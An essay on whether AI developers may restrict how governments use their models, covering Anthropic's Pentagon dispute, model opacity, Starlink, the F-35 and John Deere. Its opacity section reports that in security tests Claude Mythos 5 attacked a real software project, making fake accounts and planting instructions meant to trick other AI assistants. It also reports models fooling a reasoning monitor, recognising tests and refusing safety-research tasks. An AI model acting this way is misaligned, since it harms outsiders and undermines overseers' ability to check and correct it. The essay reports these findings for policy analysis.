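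The government can reply that a vendor is no better a judge. The vendor hasn't seen the classified facts, has no special authority over the law, and may favour whichever reading protects its reputation. This is a good reason not to give the vendor the final decision, but the government doesn't need it either, because the contract could send disagreements to a court or an independent arbiter.

Until the arbiter decides, the buyer's reading should usually prevail in a battle, since stopping to argue could get people killed. The government can more often wait a few weeks for an answer about a standing surveillance programme, and the people under surveillance are unlikely to know they have anything to challenge. The government's objection to vendor control is therefore stronger for Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare than for its ban on mass surveillance.

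Amodei also worries that surveillance law lags behind what AI can do. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. American agencies have since bought similar records from data brokers without a warrant. A few analysts could not study millions of people from these records, but an AI model could combine them into a profile of each person who attended a protest. Each purchase might be legal even though no legislature had considered the result.

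Defenders of the government say that closing such gaps is a job for Congress. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human authorisation. Until Congress acts, the government's defenders argue, a company that fills the gap is writing policy without a mandate, and Congress may have left the gap on purpose. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a usage policy as a substitute for law. But the policy limits only what agencies do with one company's product. Congress can still ban the practice, or approve it and pay for another tool.

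### Declining to take part

The second premise is harder to defend. A drug company that refuses to supply drugs for executions does not decide whether a state executes anyone, and an arms maker may also decline to make a weapon. Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with another company's model. Hegseth said that many other vendors would supply what he wanted, so it is difficult to call Anthropic's refusal a veto.

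However, it is harder for the buyer to switch vendors after it has signed. Hegseth demanded up to six more months of service from Anthropic, and the department gave its units 180 days to remove the company's products. During that time, a unit that had built its work around Claude could not easily replace it. If Anthropic had introduced a new ban in the middle of a war, it would have taken a decision away from commanders who had relied on its earlier terms. But Anthropic was refusing to drop two bans that had been in its terms from the start and that the department had already accepted.

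Supporters of the government can also fairly reply that only a few companies make the most capable models. If they all adopted the same ban, the country would in effect have a new defence policy that nobody had voted for. "Buy elsewhere" would then be poor advice, and the second premise would be largely true. A shared ban is not far-fetched, since employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

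Even then, the government would have other remedies. Congress could fund a public model or require companies to supply one. The president could try to use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened, though it is uncertain whether the Act can force a company to remove restrictions from a product. Each would be an open decision by accountable officials, which the company could challenge in court. That is more democratic than using a label meant for saboteurs to pressure a company in a negotiation.

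### Scruples the public did not choose

An argument for letting vendors set conditions has to cover conditions that people who like Anthropic's two bans would dislike. Suppose the only good model for finding tax fraud came from a company that forbade the tax authority to use it on billionaires. Most voters would want the authority to reject the deal, and if it had no alternative, they would want Congress to step in. The argument can support the company's right to propose the term, but not a duty on the government to accept it.

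Anthropic's critics can also argue that its restrictions were selective. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and its ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans. A German whose messages Claude had sorted for an American agency might ask what principle the company was defending. But democratic governments owe their own citizens special protection from surveillance, because a state that watches its voters can weaken their power to remove it. This gives Anthropic a principled reason for the line it drew, though it would not satisfy the German.

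Selectiveness is a weak reason to deny a firm the right to refuse. A company that declined all military work would be more consistent but less useful to the military. The critics' point does count against any claim that a vendor's limits represent the public's values rather than its own. Officials should weigh those limits as they would any other commercial term.

### From the premises to the conclusion

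Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if officials were never permitted to limit themselves in a contract with a firm. But governments routinely accept such limits, including delivery dates, secrecy terms and restrictions on copying software. The officials who bought Claude were exercising democratic authority when they accepted Anthropic's two bans.

This reply has limits. An official who signs a long contract binds successors who might disagree, and the public can't hold officials accountable for terms that are kept secret. A government could reasonably insist on short contracts, published conditions and a clear right to leave. It could also refuse every condition on principle, as Hegseth does in his memo, and accept that some vendors won't sell to it. The argument from democratic authority supports the government's right to choose between these policies, but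 it doesn't show that a vendor is wrong to ask for a condition.

### What both sides accept

Neither side disputes that the government may choose another vendor. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department replace Claude. Judge Lin's March injunction expressly allowed the department to move to other providers by lawful means. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's refusal of an essential term as a legitimate reason to exclude the company.

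The remaining disagreement is about how severe the consequences of a refusal may be. A vendor that insists on a term the buyer doesn't want can ordinarily expect to lose the contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. A smaller company facing such losses might accept any term, and others would learn not to object publicly.

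The government has a legitimate interest beyond its direct contracts. If it rejects Claude because of the two bans, it will not want a contractor to deliver mission-planning software that runs on Claude and is subject to the same bans. To choose another vendor, it must therefore be able to tell contractors what not to build into the systems they deliver, but it need not tell them which chatbot their payroll departments may use.

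## Opacity: does a product nobody fully understands need limits from its maker?

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. A more general argument based on the same worry is that nobody can fully explain or predict how a large AI model behaves, so its developer should limit customers to the uses it has tested.

### Three meanings of "opaque"

In the strict sense, opacity is the difficulty of explaining or predicting a model's behaviour from its parameters or design. The developer's engineers can read all the billions of numbers in a model's weights and still know no more than a customer about how it will answer a new request. They mostly have to run it and see.

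People also call a model opaque when its developer keeps facts about it secret, such as the data used or the behaviour rewarded in training. The developer could end this secrecy by publishing the facts or showing them to an auditor.

Opacity can also refer to failures that the user has no way to notice. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise applicants' medical records, and the model leaves out a diagnosis in one summary out of two hundred. The caseworkers read the summaries instead of the records, so they would never find out. This could happen even if scientists understood the model perfectly and the developer had published everything about it. The office would need to check a sample of summaries against the records.

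### The argument for limits

The argument has four premises:

1. Outside the uses a developer has tested, nobody can predict how a model will behave.
2. Some of the resulting failures are grave and harm third parties.
3. Confining customers to tested uses makes such failures rarer.
4. The developer is best placed to say where the tested uses end.

If all four are true, a developer has good grounds to forbid untested uses even when the customer is willing to take the risk. A hospital may choose to risk its own budget, but an untested use can also harm patients who did not agree to that risk.

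### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could hack. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had turned off some safety filters and, as was its practice at the time, left the models connected to the internet.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times, and in ten runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted the code to the project's maintainer, created fake accounts to press for approval,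 and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI found no real-world harm.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clearer information would have stopped the attack by recreating the situation with a simulated internet. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

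After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm someone real and was outside the exercise. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

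These results support the premise that behaviour is hard to predict. A customer might sensibly check a model by asking how it would treat an uninvolved person, but here the answer would have been falsely reassuring. A separate incident, which Anthropic analysed in September 2026, is evidence of serious harm to third parties. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

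### How much a test can show

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or fewer.

Two of those four, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did much worse in other tests. They often attacked in AISI's recreation of the July incident, and they took harmful actions roughly 30 per cent of the time when Anthropic simulated its own incident. The tests measured somewhat different things, but a customer who saw only the results from the 100 challenges would conclude that these models almost never attack outsiders.

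A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs in the 100 challenges included reasoning about a possible alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model would behave as intended. The share was much higher for newer Claude models, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or just better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra may instead have attacked more readily than it would on a real network, because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly concluded in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated.

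Other research is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to do so, then removed the difference by adjusting the model's internal activity. The same paper reports that Knecht and colleagues found little change in what reasoning models do when they state that they are being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often.

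More realistic tests may help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. They also checked that the models could not reliably distinguish the test runs from real use, which makes the result more convincing. Even so, testing a use of an AI model gives less assurance than testing a use of a ladder.

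### Restricting the purpose or the model's reach

Mythos 5 attacked the software project during AISI's authorised security exercise, a kind of work developers routinely test such models on. A contract that allowed only authorised security testing would have permitted the exercise. The problem was how the model pursued the task, and no limit on the customer's purpose could have changed that.

Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet, as it had intended. Limiting the purposes the model could be used for would not have prevented them. The organisation that runs the network is usually the one that can limit what a model can reach.

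Limits on what a product is used for still help when the damage from an error depends on the use. A model that misreads one document in two hundred is a nuisance if it sorts invoices, but could kill people if it chooses targets. AISI's evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises, so it cannot show how often a model would ignore its limits in a weapon. But an army should want to know that rate before it lets a model decide whether to fire. Opacity therefore gives some support to Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare, but none to its ban on mass surveillance, because mass surveillance would be just as objectionable with a model that everyone understood.

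### Can researchers read the network?

If researchers could work out a model's behaviour from its weights, the argument for limits would lose its first premise. They have recently made progress towards this. Many researchers had concluded that they couldn't study neurons, the simple units that make up a neural network, individually, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November 2026, challenges that view. It examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a small Llama model responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at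 once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of the neurons in one open-weight Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made it fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models and found that larger ones rely on more neurons at each step. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

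Understanding one neuron is also far from enough to predict what a whole network will do ten hours into a task. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand models fully to work that could improve safety within 18 months, partly out of concern that models' written reasoning was becoming a poorer guide to their behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

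Models are therefore still opaque, but the new methods reduce the developer's advantage over outsiders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that studying neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that training had put into open-weight models. An outsider could use similar methods on a commercial model if its developer shared the weights.

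### Is the maker best placed to draw the line?

Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave so badly, and its later review of the model's training found no single cause. In July the company had described the first three of its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. It retracted that judgement in September, after concluding that the reasoning was biased towards whatever let a model continue its task.

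The developer has resources that few customers can match. After its first search missed a fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity. It could also examine its training data and the model's internal activity. These resources are a good reason to ask the developer what went wrong, but they did not enable it to predict the failure.

Failures can also be hard to detect. AISI discovered its incident because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and a customer without such staff might have missed it. The developer might miss a failure too. Anthropic found that a monitor designed to read models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably, but they don't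 help with an installed model whose activity the developer never sees.

### The "black box" as a reason for distrust

Opacity can also be an argument against the vendor. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May 2026, Judge Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the military feared the software might contain restrictions it did not know about.

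On this view, a buyer that cannot see inside a product has to rely on the vendor's good faith. Anthropic had openly said it wanted to prevent some military uses. The Pentagon could not rule out that the company had built those preferences into Claude, so it had reason to keep Claude out of its systems.

This argument combines two separate problems, unpredictability and secrecy. Nobody can fully predict any leading model, including the OpenAI models that the Pentagon accepted, so opacity alone cannot justify singling out Anthropic. A vendor's agenda is relevant to secrecy because it supplies a motive for hiding restrictions in the model. But the main evidence of Anthropic's agenda was its public insistence on two written bans, and a company that planned to enforce its views covertly could have signed the contract and kept quiet.

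A military still has to plan for vendors whose motives it misjudges. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the company could not alter its models without the military's permission, but that does not guarantee what the weights contained at delivery. He also said the government could stop buying. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes that the judges asked about less intrusive ways to end the relationship. The Pentagon could also look for hidden restrictions by running a model on thousands of its own tasks and checking which ones the model refuses. This test might miss a restriction that appears only in rare circumstances, but it would produce evidence about the product, which a vendor's reputation does not.

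### Judgements that training puts into a model

A developer can influence how customers use a model without restricting anything in the contract. The essay *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* supports Anthropic's two bans but calls the argument over usage terms a red herring. If an intelligence officer asks a model to summarise conflicting reports about who is inside a building, training affects which report the model puts first and how much doubt it expresses. An "any lawful use" clause would not change either. The essay predicts that large buyers will want to audit and influence post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour.

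These judgements can also block work that no contract forbids. In the AISI sabotage study, two Claude models often refused to engage with the safety-research tasks, though such research is a large part of what Anthropic does.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) praises the document's openness but argues that publishing a company's values does not make the company answerable to the people those values affect. It cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to help draft principles for a model. Their version overlapped with the company's by only about half and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less bias on nine social measures and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

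Abiri also writes that the constitution does not govern the Claude models used by the military. Anthropic told *Time* only that such models "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Either way, outsiders cannot tell what values Anthropic trained into the versions that may help plan attacks. The government buying those versions has a strong claim to be told what those values are. It can also negotiate over them, but it will not get a neutral model, because training that removes the developer's judgements will replace them with someone else's.

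### Testing drugs that nobody fully understands

Scientists do not know exactly how isotretinoin clears acne or how clozapine relieves schizophrenia. The manufacturers had to submit the results of their trials to the FDA, which approved both drugs because the trials showed what they did to patients. Doctors may still prescribe the drugs for other conditions. Ignorance about how a drug works has led to outside review of the evidence, but it has not given the manufacturer a veto over use.

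Drug trials are a better guide to later use than AI tests are. A drug cannot recognise that it is being tested, as an AI model might, and patients vary less than the requests people send to a general-purpose model. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes it as significantly harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than to find out what it can do. Developers rely on the same immature tests as independent testers when they list safe uses. This weakens the argument that developers should keep setting limits because independent testing is not ready to replace them.

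When a failure could kill or seriously harm third parties, customers should hold off on using a product in a way that has not been tested. The developer is often the first to know what it has not tested, so its contract can reasonably forbid such a use temporarily. The contract should state what evidence is missing, and someone other than the developer should judge when that evidence is good enough to lift the ban. Otherwise the developer could use its own lack of knowledge to restrict its customers indefinitely.

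An independent judge would need access to facts that developers normally keep secret. Anthropic has shown that such access is possible. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic shared complete records of the July incident, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. For its own incidents, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, an initial eight weeks of access to records and employees, who could share confidential information. But Anthropic agreed to both arrangements voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide could refuse.

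## Continuing updates and service: does staying involved earn the maker a say?

The developer of a hosted model runs it for every request and may replace it with a new version every few months, whereas a drug manufacturer plays no further part once a patient has swallowed the pill. One argument for letting developers set conditions is that they never hand over a finished product, so they take part in whatever their customers do with it.

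Many products fall between a pill and a hosted model. A farmer may own a tractor outright but need the manufacturer's software to repair it. A maker that stays involved may be able to change the product, for instance by installing new software; degrade it, by limiting a function or holding back parts and updates; or withdraw it, so that it stops working. Few makers have all these powers. A manufacturer that stops supplying a spare part will degrade a tractor over several seasons but can't stop a farmer from ploughing tomorrow, whereas a satellite internet company can cut off a customer in minutes.

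### The argument from taking part

Someone who sells a car to a stranger is not usually to blame if the stranger drives it to a bank robbery a year later. But a taxi driver who learns on the way what his passenger is planning, and drives on, is helping with the robbery. Applied to technology, the argument runs:

1. A maker that keeps supplying a service takes part in what the customer does with it.
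2. Taking part in an act brings some responsibility for it.
3. Anyone who would share responsibility for an act may set conditions on helping, or stop.
4. So a maker that keeps supplying a service may set conditions on its use, or stop.

The first premise is too broad. An electricity company powers the home computers that people use to commit fraud, but few people would say it takes part in the fraud. The taxi driver is different because he knows about this robbery and his driving contributes directly to it. A maker's claim is likewise stronger when it knows about a particular use and its service contributes substantially to it.

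The third premise also needs a limit, because a right to stop helping doesn't include a right to stop suddenly without regard for the person relying on the help. The driver may refuse to go on to the bank, but he may not leave his passenger in the middle of a motorway.

### The duty to warn after a sale

The law already gives makers some duties after a sale. In the 1950s General Motors learned that the power brakes on some new Buicks could fail. It told its dealers to fix the cars that came in, but did not warn the owners. After one owner's brakes failed, he took the car to a garage, where a mechanic forgot about the fault, drove the car and crushed a colleague's leg. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the company should have warned owners once it knew of the danger.

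The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often guide judges, set out a general test in 1998. A seller must warn if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on four things:

- whether the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk
- whether it can identify the users and assume that they don't know about the risk
- whether a warning would reach them in time to act on it
- whether the risk is great enough to justify the trouble

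The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive is stricter about software. A manufacturer that still controls a product's software can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply one needed for safety. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

These rules support the second premise, because a maker's duties grow with its ability to reach users and change the product. A developer can warn every customer of a hosted model within minutes, so it has little excuse for not doing so. But a duty to warn doesn't give the maker the power to forbid a use. General Motors had to tell owners about the brakes, and the owners could then decide whether to drive. The duty also concerns defects, so it doesn't support moral limits on a product that works as intended.

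### The argument from dependence

The more a buyer depends on its supplier, the more it has to fear from any right the supplier has to stop service. Even if the supplier never threatens to stop, a defence ministry that worries about losing the service may drop a plan or accept a higher price to stay on good terms.

The law has long recognised this danger with essential services. Electricity and water companies must generally serve anyone in their area who pays and give notice before disconnecting a home. They can't cut off a household because they dislike how it uses the electricity or water.

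Continuing service therefore strengthens both arguments. A maker that does more of the work shares more of the responsibility, and its customer is usually less able to manage without it. So it matters which power the maker used and how much warning it gave.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, began sending Starlink terminals to Ukraine soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The terminals are dishes that connect to the internet through the company's satellites. A user can own the dish, but it works only where SpaceX provides coverage.

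Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. The Ukrainians had thought that coverage already reached Crimea, but it did not. Many people believe that Musk switched off existing coverage to stop the attack, a story that comes from an extract from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography. The extract said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* reported that Isaacson soon corrected this.

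Snopes (2023) points out that Musk's own version still amounts to admitting that he decided to prevent the attack. But the correction means that SpaceX refused to extend a service, which is easier to defend than withdrawing one. SpaceX also knew about a specific attack that would have depended on its satellites, so it was in much the same position as the taxi driver.

Musk's reasons were more open to challenge. According to Isaacson, Musk thought the attack would cause a major war, a risk that an internet company is poorly placed to judge. An adviser to Ukraine's president replied that civilians and children were dying because of the refusal. Musk later said that American sanctions on Crimea also prevented SpaceX from providing coverage there without the US government's approval. If so, the government could have made the decision openly, and it was better placed than SpaceX to weigh the risk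 of a wider war.

Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* describes a separate, more troubling incident, which Reuters reported in July 2025 based on unnamed sources. The sources said that in autumn 2022 Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Musk shut down Starlink during Ukrainian Armed Forces' counteroffensive in 2022*. SpaceX suggested that the report was inaccurate. If the report is right, the company cut off soldiers who were using its service in battle. Responsibility for the offensive cannot justify that, because cutting communications without warning endangers the people who rely on them, including those calling for a medic.

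In February 2023 SpaceX limited Ukraine's ability to direct drones through Starlink, citing a breach of its terms, according to Euromaidan Press' *UP*. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, confirmed that it had acted to restrict offensive use but gave no details. Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'* reports that Musk has said the terms forbid offensive military use because Starlink is a "civilian system".

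This limit was easier to justify than a blackout because it was based on a written term and left ordinary communications working. But SpaceX had supplied an army at war for a year before it acted. Without details, commanders also could not tell which of their drones would still fly. Publishing the exact limit a few weeks in advance would have kept SpaceX out of the attacks it objected to and given Ukraine time to find another radio link.

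SpaceX's control has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 the company blocked unregistered terminals in the country after Russian forces began using Starlink to guide drones. A product that didn't depend on its maker after sale would have kept working for anyone who obtained it.

### The F-35 and the missing kill switch

After the United States briefly stopped military aid and intelligence-sharing to Ukraine in March 2025, European politicians began to ask whether it could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to their countries. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt said that talk of a "kill switch" was more than a rumour. Nobody has published evidence of a switch, and the Pentagon's F-35 office denied that one existed. Belgian and Swiss defence officials also said their governments could use the aircraft independently.

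The operators still depend heavily on the United States. The F-35 recognises threats using data files that mostly come from American laboratories, and it needs spare parts from a shared international pool and regular software updates. An air force that lost this support could still fly the next morning, but after some months it would have fewer aircraft ready, and their information about enemy radars would be out of date. The United States could therefore seriously degrade the aircraft, even if it cannot turn them off.

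Most of that power belongs to the US government, not to Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft. This answers the objection that nobody elected the supplier, at least for Americans, but it does little to answer it for Danes, who didn't elect the US government either.

Supplying parts can also make a country responsible for how others use the aircraft. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel, finding a clear risk that Israel would use them in serious violations of the laws of war. The Dutch Supreme Court later ruled that this decision belonged to the government and told it to reassess the export licence.

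A supplier may have good reason to stop helping one user but be unable to do so without harming the others. In September 2024, Britain suspended about 30 licences for arms exports to Israel but exempted parts that went into the shared F-35 pool. It said it could not keep those parts from Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme.

### John Deere and the repair of tractors

A maker can create the involvement it then relies on, as John Deere did with its tractors. Modern tractors contain a lot of software, and some repairs require a computer program to diagnose the fault or make a new part work. Deere gave the full version of its repair program only to authorised dealers. A farmer whose combine harvester stopped during the harvest might have to wait for a dealer, even if the mechanical repair was simple.

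Deere told the US government in 2015 that farmers own their tractors but have only a licence to use the software in them. Critics often overstate this as a claim that farmers don't own their tractors at all. That year the government's copyright officials allowed owners to bypass software locks for repairs, but the permission was of limited use to farmers who lacked the tools to do so.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued Deere in January 2025 with Illinois and Minnesota, and three more states joined later. They accuse Deere of using the restrictions to monopolise repairs, which it denies. Farmers had already brought a class action. In April 2026 Deere agreed to settle that case for $99 million and to make repair tools available to farmers for ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement did not resolve the FTC's suit.

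Deere's case is relevant because farmers' dependence on the company for repairs was partly its own doing, though it did not restrict end uses such as what farmers could grow or where they could plough. A maker can't fairly keep customers from repairing a product and then argue that its continuing role in repairs earns it a say. The taxi driver's responsibility, by contrast, comes from work the passenger asked him to do.

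Deere had a better argument about safety and pollution, since repair tools could also let an owner disable emissions controls. But the Environmental Protection Agency said in February 2026 that clean-air law did not justify withholding them. A rule against disabling the controls addresses that problem more directly than a rule about who may use the tools.

### What Anthropic could do to an installed Claude

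The Pentagon's case against Anthropic began with a fear much like the Europeans' about the F-35. In March 2026, the government told a court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. In its August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to support this claim.

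Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that a Claude model on a military system doesn't change or get worse by itself, and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. The company can't see what military users ask. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't intervene. Anthropic can't patch the model either. It has to train a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it for use.

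The government changed its argument during the case. On 17 March Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" the company would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the danger from new versions. Government lawyers eventually said that access to a model already in use was not the department's "true concern".

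Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the department's other decision to exclude Anthropic, still warned in September of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A model could fail this way without a remote switch if its training made it refuse a task halfway through. But the copy the department had tested would already have that tendency to refuse.

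The government's worry about new versions is harder to dismiss. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said AI was changing so fast that it made little difference whether the court considered the model in use or the one the military would need three months later (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). The government's lawyer also spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A military that can keep its present model is safe from a sudden shutdown, but it may have to accept new conditions to keep up with its enemies. The F-35's operators face similar gradual pressure.

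The court's findings also weaken Anthropic's own position. If the company can't see, change or stop what an installed model does, it takes little part in each use beyond having trained and delivered the model and helped the customer with it. That justifies setting conditions before each delivery and refusing to supply the next version, but not claiming a role in decisions made with a copy that already works without the company. By this standard, Anthropic can justify its two bans, which were in its terms from the start, but not a demand that officers phone for permission during a battle, which Michael says the company made.

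### The same model, hosted or published

If the Pentagon used the same Claude model on Anthropic's own computers, Anthropic would run the model for every request and could learn what the requests were for, unless it had agreed not to look. The argument from taking part would apply in full. If an agency used the model to build files on peaceful protesters, Anthropic would be doing much of the work.

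The argument from dependence would also apply in full, because a hosted model can disappear quickly. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Anthropic). Every customer lost Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the US government's order about foreign users. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. When the order ended, Mythos 5 returned at first only to US organisations that the government had approved. A foreign hospital that relied on Mythos 5 would have suffered from a decision that neither the hospital nor Anthropic had made.

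OpenAI runs its models in the cloud and applies its own filters, so it seems to take a larger part in each Pentagon use than Anthropic did. That gives it a better claim to set conditions, even though it agreed to "any lawful use".

If the developer publishes the weights instead, the argument fails, because the developer takes no part in what people do with their own copies. It is still responsible for the decision to publish, as a car dealer is for selling to someone who is obviously drunk, but that is a reason to be careful before the release. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it should announce the flaw publicly, since it can't identify the users.

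Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own servers. That company takes part in each use, even though it didn't make the model. So where continuing involvement justifies a say, that say belongs to whoever runs the service. A developer can't claim one on that basis merely because it trained the model.

### Notice, retained copies and handovers

A contract can let a maker stop service while giving the customer time to switch. The simplest way is to require as much notice as it takes to find and test a replacement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cited an estimate that replacing Claude would take at least three months. Operators would have to change the data they fed into the system, rearrange how they shared it with intelligence agencies, and check that the new model worked as they expected. A month's notice would have been too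 short, but the six months the president allowed was probably enough for most units.

The terms a customer accepts for one version should also stay fixed for as long as it uses that version, and the maker should announce any new terms before the customer moves its work to the next. This would address much of the government's fear of new red lines, though the maker could still ask for more at each renewal.

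Sometimes a maker can't reasonably wait out a notice period. If SpaceX learned that a militia was using Starlink to direct a massacre, it shouldn't have to give three months' notice before cutting off service. A contract can list a few such grounds for stopping service immediately and require an independent arbiter to review the decision within days. The list has to be short and specific, because a clause allowing immediate withdrawal for any "misuse" would make the notice period worthless.

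A retained copy protects the customer for longer. With an installed model, the contract need only let the customer keep using its current version. With a hosted model, the developer could leave a copy of the weights with a neutral third party, which would release it if the developer closed down or broke its promise to give notice. Businesses already protect themselves this way against the failure of software suppliers. A frontier model is harder to store safely, since a thief would gain a very powerful tool. The customer would also need its own computers and engineers to run it.

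A copy also becomes outdated. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* points out that the Pentagon needs AI systems that work today and that it can modify and upgrade. A retained copy gives the Pentagon time to change vendors but can't replace a vendor indefinitely. For a service that an army can't do without, a second supplier is safer than a retained copy.

Lastly, the parties can agree on the terms of a handover before they fall out. In March 2026 Anthropic offered to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost, with continuing help from its engineers. President Trump had already threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. The offer was generous and the threat may have been unnecessary, but commanders should not have had to depend on either during a war. A handover clause would have settled how long the help would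 last, who would pay, and whether the two bans still applied in the meantime.

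## The vendor's expertise: does knowing the product best justify forbidding uses?

Anthropic's offer to keep supplying the Pentagon during the phase-out included help from its engineers, who know things about Claude that nobody at the Pentagon does. Another argument for letting developers restrict use is based on this kind of knowledge. If a developer's engineers know best what its model does well and badly, perhaps the developer should decide what customers may do with it.

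### The product and the setting

A vendor can know how its product works, how often it fails and what makes it fail without knowing who will use it, whom a mistake would hurt or what people would use instead. A chainsaw manufacturer knows how much strain will break the chain, but the forester knows how steep the slope is and whether anyone is standing below the tree.

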